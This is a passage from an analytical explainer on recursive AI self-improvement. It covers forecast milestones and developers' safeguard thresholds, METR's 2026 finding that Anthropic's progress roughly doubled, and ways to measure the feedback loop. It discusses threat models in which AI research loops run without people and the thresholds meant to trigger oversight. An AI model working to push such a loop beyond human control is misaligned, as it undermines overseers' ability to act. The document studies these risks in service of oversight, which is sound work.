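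Chen and colleagues came closer to a real round of the loop when they used one Claude model to help train a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training, and asked Sonnet to correct all ten failures. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

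Sonnet improved the model with about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than developers normally use, even though the model was already slightly more capable than Sonnet. However, the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to correct. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as AI systems become more capable, because some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would prevent an agent from testing 150 ideas in a weekend.

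The experiment also gives no estimate of the multiplication factor k, because it stopped after one round and Sonnet improved Opus's behavior rather than its research ability.

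## How large a lead over humans has been proposed as the threshold?

Forecasters and AI companies have specified how good AI would have to be at AI research before they would expect or fear rapid self-improvement. Their thresholds vary widely. One requires only that AI systems replace a company's researchers at up to five times the cost. Another requires systems about ten times as good as the best researcher, each working 30 times as fast, with 30 of them for every researcher on staff.

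### Copies, speed and skill

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the most precise definitions. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence in less than a year. It has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder handles the coding in AI research. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 agents for every human researcher, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
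- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the best researcher's whole job, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher has the same speed and number of copies, but is also more skilled. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.
- An artificial superintelligence has a double lead of this kind at every cognitive task, and the comparison is with professionals across a whole field instead of one company.

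Thirty copies at 30 times the speed amount to 900 times the labour. Nothing in the forecast makes 30 a critical value. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that interviewers in an earlier study asked about a similar workforce, and Forethought's simulation used the same two numbers.

The number of copies depends on the company's chips as well as the AI. The company in the scenario owns the equivalent of ten million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and 5% of them would run about 50,000 agents at the required speed, or 30 for each of its roughly 1,700 researchers. A company with the same AI system and staff but a tenth of the chips could run only 5,000 agents, so it would miss the milestone.

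Kokotajlo and Lifland measure leads as ratios, so doubling a lead means squaring it. They asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For "research taste" alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, it was 3.25 times. They use a lead over the best human of about 10 times, which is roughly the square of 3.25. Squaring 6.25 instead would give a lead of about 39 times.

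This milestone also depends on whom the company hires. If better recruitment cut the best researcher's lead over the median from 3.25 times to 2 times, an AI would need to be only 4 times as good as the best researcher, instead of 10 times.

### From a lead to a pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach a progress multiplier to each milestone, which is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it. They also estimate how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more computing power for training:

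| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

(They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.)

The coder speeds up coding about 100-fold but research only 5-fold, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how much fast coding would speed up research in several ways. A company could concentrate its chips on one project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste computing power (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because identical copies share blind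 spots. Together these guesses give 5.8, which they lower to 5. A similar breakdown for the superhuman researcher gave 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to distrust the 5 as well.

For the researcher they rely on two other calculations. One starts with the whole staff working 30 times as fast on the same chips, so that each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work:

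1. Six AI safety researchers estimated that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their usual speed.
2. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth.
3. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
4. They multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halve the result for lack of diversity. This gives 26.

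The other calculation starts from guesses by five current or former employees of AI companies about how many times faster AI would progress with 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times the speed. Their answers averaged about 5. Doubling this to convert from all AI progress to software progress, then multiplying by the same 2.5, gives 24.

The agreement, which Kokotajlo and Lifland find surprising, is weak support because both results contain the 2.5, which comes from the same eight friends. The first result also depends on lowering 60% to 40%. Without that adjustment, the 7 would be about 14 and the first result about 50. Leaving out the 2.5 reduces both results to about 10, close to the median of 8 that Forethought chose for the same 900-fold workforce.

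The multiplier of 250 is 25 times the tenfold lead in research taste. This assumes that the pace of research rises in proportion to taste, even far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if an AI chose experiments that were twice as valuable, research would go twice as fast even if each experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer to the claim that slow experiments must cap progress, and Tadepalli's model does not include this possibility. But it works only while taste can keep improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect room for at least a thousandfold improvement, because human researchers differ so much in taste and show no sign of being near a limit. They call this highly speculative.

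For superintelligence, the forecast multiplies by another 8, a factor lowered from a naive estimate of about 18. A disclaimer added in December 2025 acknowledges that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines its coding milestone, the "Automated Coder", as full automation of coding, and superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

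### Replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

AI companies need thresholds for a different purpose, which is to decide when their models call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either is enough:

- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
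- AI progress becomes twice as fast, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

The replacement test requires no lead over humans. AI workers could pass it while producing a fifth as much per dollar as people, provided they could do everything that the staff do. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a much lower threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher". The human baseline has gone from one junior employee to the entire research staff, which suggests that it is a judgement about when to act rather than an estimate of where an explosion begins.

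A replacement test can also trigger too late. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The doubling test can detect such a speedup.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, so a return to an earlier fast period would not count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying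 that this threshold appears to have been crossed already.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes OpenAI's highest threshold from the second version of the company's safety framework. This threshold also describes a worker and an outcome. The worker is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The outcome is an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

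The critic who quotes this threshold says it can't be measured, because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months are "several". The critic proposes halting instead when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That threshold would be clearer, though hard to measure on such long tasks, and it would track what AI can do rather than how fast AI is improving.

Google DeepMind likewise describes the danger by its outcome. To show how widely developers acknowledge the problem, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes the company's 2025 description of the risk from models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could lead to the unsafe spread of other powerful models. The description gives no figure for how much acceleration would be too much.

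The figures that do exist are hard to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI count all AI progress while Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software. Suppose that chips and software normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, and that the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate. To reach 81, software then has to improve 27-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. As 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, software progress has to be three times as fast. The last column of the next table uses Forethought's median value of 0.3 for how strongly extra labour affects the pace:

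| Threshold | Speed-up of all AI progress | Speed-up of software | Increase in research labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's doubling | 2 | 3 | 40-fold |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder | 3 | 5 | 210-fold |
| OpenAI's fivefold pace | 5 | 9 | 1,500-fold |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's doubling takes as much extra labour as 40 copies of the research staff would provide, and OpenAI's threshold is far more demanding. The figures in the last column depend heavily on Forethought's value of 0.3. With 0.6 instead, Anthropic's doubling would need only about six times the labour.

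### What researchers would watch for

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked which milestones would indicate that automated research was about to speed up AI progress. Few of the milestones the researchers named were defined by how far AI outperforms people.

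One researcher at a leading company pointed to a 40-hour time horizon, roughly what a press report has since attributed to GPT-6 Astra. A professor suggested that AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software in which researchers build many AI systems. A researcher at a nonprofit wanted to see AI train a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. The same researcher also proposed a tenfold "uplift", meaning that AI makes researchers ten times as productive. A PhD student wanted AI to invent a new method of training models after their main training run and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters.

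The proposal closest to a critical size was one researcher's "bootstrapping level", the point at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. People then no longer have to check every attempt, so human time stops limiting how fast the model learns. The agents' success on automatically scored problems suggests that the self-improvement loop needs this ability. But a model that ranks its answers well might still run out of better answers to find.

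These were individual suggestions from a sample that Field and colleagues did not choose at random, and 25 of the 182 researchers they invited took part. The interviewees disagreed about whether "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments, were a good idea. Every threshold here involves a trade-off that one interviewee, a forecaster, described. A concrete threshold, such as ten thousand correct lines of code, is easy to measure, but "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion that people are worried about.

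The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, started a project on this problem in August 2026 with a grant of $875,000. It argues that no agreed signals exist for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. The project aims to find thresholds that developers and governments can act on, and to work out what they should do as systems approach them, according to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, begins this work by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. That approach distinguishes between kinds of process rather than measuring how far AI is ahead of people.

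### The thresholds side by side

In this table, "level of ability" marks a threshold that is neither a lead over people nor a property of the improvement process.

| Threshold | What it compares | Unit | Human baseline | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Coding in AI research | 30 times the speed, 30 agents per researcher | Company's best coder | Relative |
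| Superhuman AI researcher (same forecast) | All AI research | Same | Company's best researcher | Relative |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (same forecast) | Research skill | Twice the gap between median and best, plus the same speed and copies | Company's median and best researchers | Relative |
| Artificial superintelligence (same forecast) | Every cognitive task | Twice the gap between median and best | Median and best professionals in each field | Relative |
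| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Coding | Full automation | Human coders | Relative, no lead needed |
| Replacement of staff (Anthropic) | All research and engineering jobs | Up to 5 times the cost | Whole research staff | Relative, no lead needed |
| Doubled progress (Anthropic) | Pace of AI progress | 2 times | Pace without much AI help | Relative, with an absolute condition |
| Superhuman research scientist (OpenAI) | Research ability | None specified | Human research scientists | Relative |
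| Faster generations (OpenAI) | Time for one generation of improvement | One-fifth | Pace in 2024 | Relative |
| Risk description (Google DeepMind) | Pace of AI progress | None specified | None specified | Outcome without a threshold value |
| Two-month horizon (OpenAI's critic) | Length of tasks | Working time | Skilled people | Level of ability |
| 40-hour horizon (interviewee) | Length of tasks | Working time | Skilled people | Level of ability |
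| Tenfold uplift (interviewee) | Researchers' productivity | 10 times | Researchers without AI | Relative |
| Correct code, a model trained alone or a new training method (interviewees) | Finished work | Lines or parameters | None | Level of ability |
| Bootstrapping level (interviewee) | Judgement of its own answers | Can or can't | None | Nearly absolute |
| True recursive self-improvement (Jackson) | Kinds of AI development | Configuration | None | Nearly absolute |

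Even the outcome measures are mostly relative to human performance. A doubled or fivefold pace of progress is a lead over the pace that people achieved with little or no help from AI, though the comparison is between whole research programmes instead of individual workers.

### Would crossing one start an explosion?

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the factor by which AI speeds up research keeps growing after AI overtakes the best researchers. That growth, rather than the initial lead, is why progress accelerates. Each gap between milestones would take people about five times as long to cross as the one before, yet the forecast has AI crossing the three gaps in roughly four months, four months and two months. If the speedup stopped growing at 25-fold, the step to a superintelligent researcher would take nine months and the step after that nearly four years, so progress would come in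 a burst and then slow.

The growth in the multiplier depends on guesses about returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people would need ten years of research to automate a median researcher and another five to reach a superhuman one. Those five years add about 0.6 doublings of cumulative research and make the AI's work about five times as valuable, or 2.3 doublings, which gives an r of about 4. If the last step took ten years, r would be 2.3. Forethought's estimate is 1.2, mostly because it starts from how efficiently software can match older results, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland also give weight to results that older methods might never reach. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs.

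A faster pace is even weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because people can keep a loop going even when k, the further improvement that each improvement produces, is below 1. Progress at twice the human pace requires a k of only 0.5, and five times the human pace requires a k of 0.8.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by requiring that the doubling be of a kind that, if the trend continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". This is the only condition in the companies' thresholds about where the process is heading, and it includes no number. It also doesn't require the acceleration to continue without more people or chips.

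*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion, much as Jack Clark distinguishes "prosaic" from "maximalist" self-improvement. In weak recursion, AI helps people build better AI, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. Strong recursion needs no people. A doubled pace of research could come from either kind, so it can't show which is happening. The essay accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but finds almost no evidence of strong recursion. The distinction is useful, although even strong recursion could fade if each successor were harder to improve.

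Replacing the whole staff demands the smallest lead over humans, but it comes closer to what Good's argument needs because the loop could then run without people. However, with an r of 0.8, the loop could still fade after a company passed Anthropic's replacement test.

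## Could the threshold be detected in an AI developer's own progress?

Contests between AI systems and engineers compare how well each can design. To find out whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, researchers have to look inside a company whose AI helps build its own successors. In 2026 Anthropic published several figures of this kind and then let METR examine its internal data.

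### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Discussions of self-improvement often run together four quantities:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of its research that AI leads
- the progress multiplier, or how much AI help speeds up AI progress
- k, the further improvement that each improvement produces

Only k determines whether the loop could continue without people, and the other three can all rise while k stays below 1. Suppose a company's staff contribute one unit of progress in every round, and each unit of progress leads to another half unit in the next round because the improved AI helps with the research:

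| Round | Code AI writes | Research AI leads | Progress multiplier | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 1% | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 8% | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 85% | 17% | 1.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 26% | 1.94 | 0.5 |

The percentages in this example are arbitrary. Each AI system does more of the work than the last, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, so k doesn't change. By the fifth round, progress is almost twice as fast as the staff could manage alone. If the staff all left, progress would fade, with the next three rounds bringing 0.97, 0.48 and 0.24 units.

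An observer could work out k by dividing each increase in the multiplier by the one before. Here the increases are 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06, so k is 0.5. If k were 1.1, they would be 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on. The calculation needs two increases, so the observer must know the pace in at least three successive rounds. It also works only if the staff's own contribution stays the same. If the company hired enough people to raise that contribution by 20% a round, its pace would eventually rise by 20% a round too, even if k were still 0.5.

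### How much of the work does Claude do?

Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though nobody outside the company has audited that figure.

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code seems to go into additional experiments. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were never run because each took a day or two to program, but that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. People presumably tried their most promising ideas first, so the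 additional experiments are probably worth less on average than the ones they would have run anyway.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more relevant, since it covers research as well as code. It sorts research work by how much Claude contributed. The share that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% or less in early 2026 to 26% in August. Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks, but that Anthropic recorded none that Claude completed entirely by itself. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

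The rise is steep, and thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the company is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. However, the index has no direct connection with k. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that AI can do sets a ceiling on research output. If 26% were that share, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times what the staff could produce alone, or 1.35 times if no task could make up for another. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%. Even if we knew the ceiling exactly, we would not know whether the next improvement will be easier or harder to make than the last.

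### What can a developer's staff report?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that automated research posed very little risk, based partly on a survey of how its employees used Claude Opus 4.6. In a May 2026 review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of what METR had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

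METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options, but a better survey must also specify which quantity respondents should estimate. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The two can differ greatly if people spend the time they save on less important work. METR also warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

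Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such a claim more exactly. AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to keep the AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that point. The definition concerns the value of labour, and extra labour speeds up progress less than proportionally. With Forethought's median value of 0.3 for the strength of that effect, even a true fourfold gain would make software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

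In October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. On Forethought's value, a twelvefold increase in labour would make software progress only about 2.1 times as fast, so staff could honestly report productivity gains much larger than the speedup in the company's AI progress.

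### Anthropic's own estimates of its pace

By August 2026, Anthropic was making a weaker claim than in February. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its new risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that new models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains.

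Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

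In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models, which dated from July, were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

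Anthropic continued to publish estimates when it released models. thezvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gives a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives about 1.7 times. Both are less than a doubling. METR's November estimate was higher than the one for Haiku, at 1.9 times, because METR added recent unreleased models to the data. Much of the apparent rise is therefore a revised estimate of the same trend. The three figures don't measure the pace in three successive rounds of the loop, so they don't show that it is accelerating.

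### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

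METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Because it used the date when each model became available to most employees, it could include models the company never released. This matters because a model can help build its successor long before its public release, or without ever being released.

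METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's later rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

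The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the finding depends partly on the choice of scale.

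When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a single rate for the whole period since October 2025 would understate the latest pace.

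METR looked for the cause of the acceleration mainly by ruling out alternatives. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't responsible. Other causes unrelated to AI help probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. Employees told METR that AI mainly assisted people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

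Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If so, publishing the most useful evidence about an intelligence explosion would also make one more likely.

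### "Not yet twice" and "about twice"

Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The two claims are easier to reconcile than they seem because they cover different months and make different comparisons. METR's data run well past the July models. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, which gives the progress multiplier. METR compared progress since October 2025 with earlier progress, so its figure of 1.9 includes every cause of the change.

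METR's central figures imply that extra help from AI multiplied the company's pace of progress by roughly 1.6, which is less than a doubling, although the overall pace nearly doubled. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Attributing 80% of this to AI leaves 0.18 for everything else, so the company would have progressed at a pace of 1.18 without the extra AI help. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6.

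The true multiplier is probably somewhat higher. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, but the calculation treats their pace in that period as if they had worked without it. Improvements also get harder to find, so AI may have had to offset a slowdown before it could produce any acceleration. METR considered an overall acceleration surprising because overcoming diminishing returns would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input.

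Anthropic's twofold criterion for stronger safeguards is harder to meet than METR's comparison because its baseline is the company's fastest earlier pace. An unusually slow baseline period could therefore produce METR's result even if Anthropic's criterion wasn't met. But this doesn't fully vindicate the public August report, because the private estimate was so close to two.

### How strong is the loop?

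A multiplier of 1.6 can be translated into k only by assuming how long the loop has been running. If the staff's own contribution is 1 and k is constant, the multiplier is 1 + k after one round of feedback and eventually settles at 1/(1 − k). The table applies both formulas to the multiplier of 1.6, and to 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's plausible range, as if AI had caused all of the acceleration:

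| Progress multiplier | k if only one round has fed back | k if the pace has settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

Most of these values are below 1, and the only one above 1 depends on assuming both the fastest plausible pace and a loop that has barely started. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so more than one round has probably passed. However, if k rises as AI takes over more of the work, it could pass 1 later even though it is well below 1 now. Using a different method, Chan and colleagues similarly judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

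Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper METR introduces in a note, ask whether feedback could sustain an acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. METR's data can't test this. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training computing power as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that doesn't show the acceleration would have happened without any growth. To find out, someone would have to estimate how much each input contributes to the pace, then subtract the contributions from outside the loop.

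One could object that this test is stricter than practical purposes require. AI companies are buying more chips and hiring more people, and an acceleration that depends on this could still outpace everyone's preparations. But it could also end when the money runs out, so whether the acceleration depends on added chips and staff affects how long it would last.

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength means k, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and progress would settle at only 1.1 to 1.25 times the pace of the staff alone. METR's central figures imply a loop two to four times as strong, though its lowest plausible figure is not far above Naam's highest.

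Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need for them. OpenAI's models completed 86% of the tasks under 15 minutes without human intervention. Their time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. Benchmarks give much longer horizons at the same success rate. METR's tests gave Claude Mythos Preview three hours, and Naam calculates from Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra should have horizons of about four and 11 hours. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks imply, though he acknowledges that the tasks aren't directly comparable.

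These records are good evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory alone. They are weaker evidence about k, because AI can also strengthen the loop by helping people, which seems to be how most of the acceleration at Anthropic happened. If a researcher steps in for five minutes, the task counts as a failure of autonomy, even if the AI saved the researcher a day. The horizon may also be flat partly because researchers are likely to give models harder and vaguer jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better at every job.

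Naam's argument is strongest against the weakest part of METR's evidence, the AECI, which measures tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI agents have done best against people. If progress increasingly depends on choosing the right problem, a doubled pace on benchmarks could overstate how much better each model is at building the next. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

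### Taking the AI away

The most direct way to measure AI's contribution is to withdraw it at random. METR (2026) tried this with 57 developers working on open-source software, whom it paid $50 an hour:

1. A developer describes a task before starting it.
2. METR assigns the task at random to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
3. The developer does the task and records the time taken.
4. METR compares the average times for the two groups of tasks.

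METR reported in February 2026 that the spread of AI tools had made this kind of measurement harder. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part in such a trial, or may hold back the tasks on which they would miss it most. The trial would then underestimate how much AI helps.

A developer such as Anthropic could avoid some of this by withdrawing only its newest model from randomly chosen research teams. Those teams would use the previous model for two months, with the same number of chips as the other teams, and the company would compare the two groups' progress. This would come much closer to measuring the feedback, because it would show how much one generation's improvement speeds up work on the next.

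Suppose the new model came from a doubling of software efficiency and made its teams 30% faster. The loop would accelerate only if that 30% outweighed the growing difficulty of the research. In Forethought's median simulation, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 19% longer for the same workforce, so a 30% gain would be enough. With the average values that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill, each doubling makes the next take about twice as long, so a 30% gain would be far too small. The developer would therefore have to combine the trial with a measurement of how quickly improvements get harder to find.

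The historical record is poor evidence about this because staff, chips and the difficulty of the problems all grew together. Ho and Whitfill could not separate these effects in their data, so they called for experiments. A developer could give matched teams the same research problem and change one thing at a time. Varying the size of the teams would show how much effort people waste on duplicated work. Varying their supply of chips would show whether clever researchers can succeed with fewer experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about. To measure the growing difficulty, some teams could start from the software of three years ago and others from today's. The teams with the old software would have an unfair advantage if they remembered what came next, so the problem would have to be one that few people had worked on since.

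Such experiments would take researchers and chips away from other work. They would also be most informative about the near future, because a trial with today's models can't measure the returns to a workforce a thousand times as large.

### Records that developers already keep

Some of the most useful evidence wouldn't require an experiment. Anthropic has detailed records of the rate at which software becomes more efficient, which is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. According to METR's description, quoted by thezvi, the data it saw included the history of algorithmic efficiency in training, improvements in the cost of running models, and the company's spending on AI agents, headcount and training computing power. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs would give an estimate of r based on one company's complete records, whereas Ho and Whitfill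 had to use public figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power.

That estimate would have to include the work of the AI systems. If a company counted only its people's work, the AI systems' contribution would be mistaken for better returns to human effort, and r would come out too high. This is why Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. They note that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They propose giving the figures to governments and independent auditors, which would partly address McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap.

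Developers could also report generation time, the length of one round of the loop, from the day staff start using one model to the day they start using another that the first helped to build. This may be longer than the gap between new models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so they arrived one or two months apart. But if the October model mostly used ideas that researchers developed in spring with an older model's help, that round took about six months, and several rounds overlapped. To measure generation time, a company would have to record which model its researchers used for each important improvement. It could then also check whether rounds are getting shorter, which is one of Ord's two conditions for growth without limit in a finite time.

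### Why no finite record is enough

Ord warns that returns over a finite period, however well measured, can't show whether growth will explode. Suppose a measure of capability has doubled in the past year. Both an exponential curve and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, can pass through the values at the start and end of that year. Between those points the curves differ by at most about 6%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. A year later, the exponential has reached four times the starting value and the hyperbola is infinite.

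Longer records help, but a curve that fits past data closely can still predict badly once the process behind the data changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability. It judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit, which is a fairer test than how closely it matched the data used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributes this to the arrival of reasoning models, which may have caused only a burst of faster progress.
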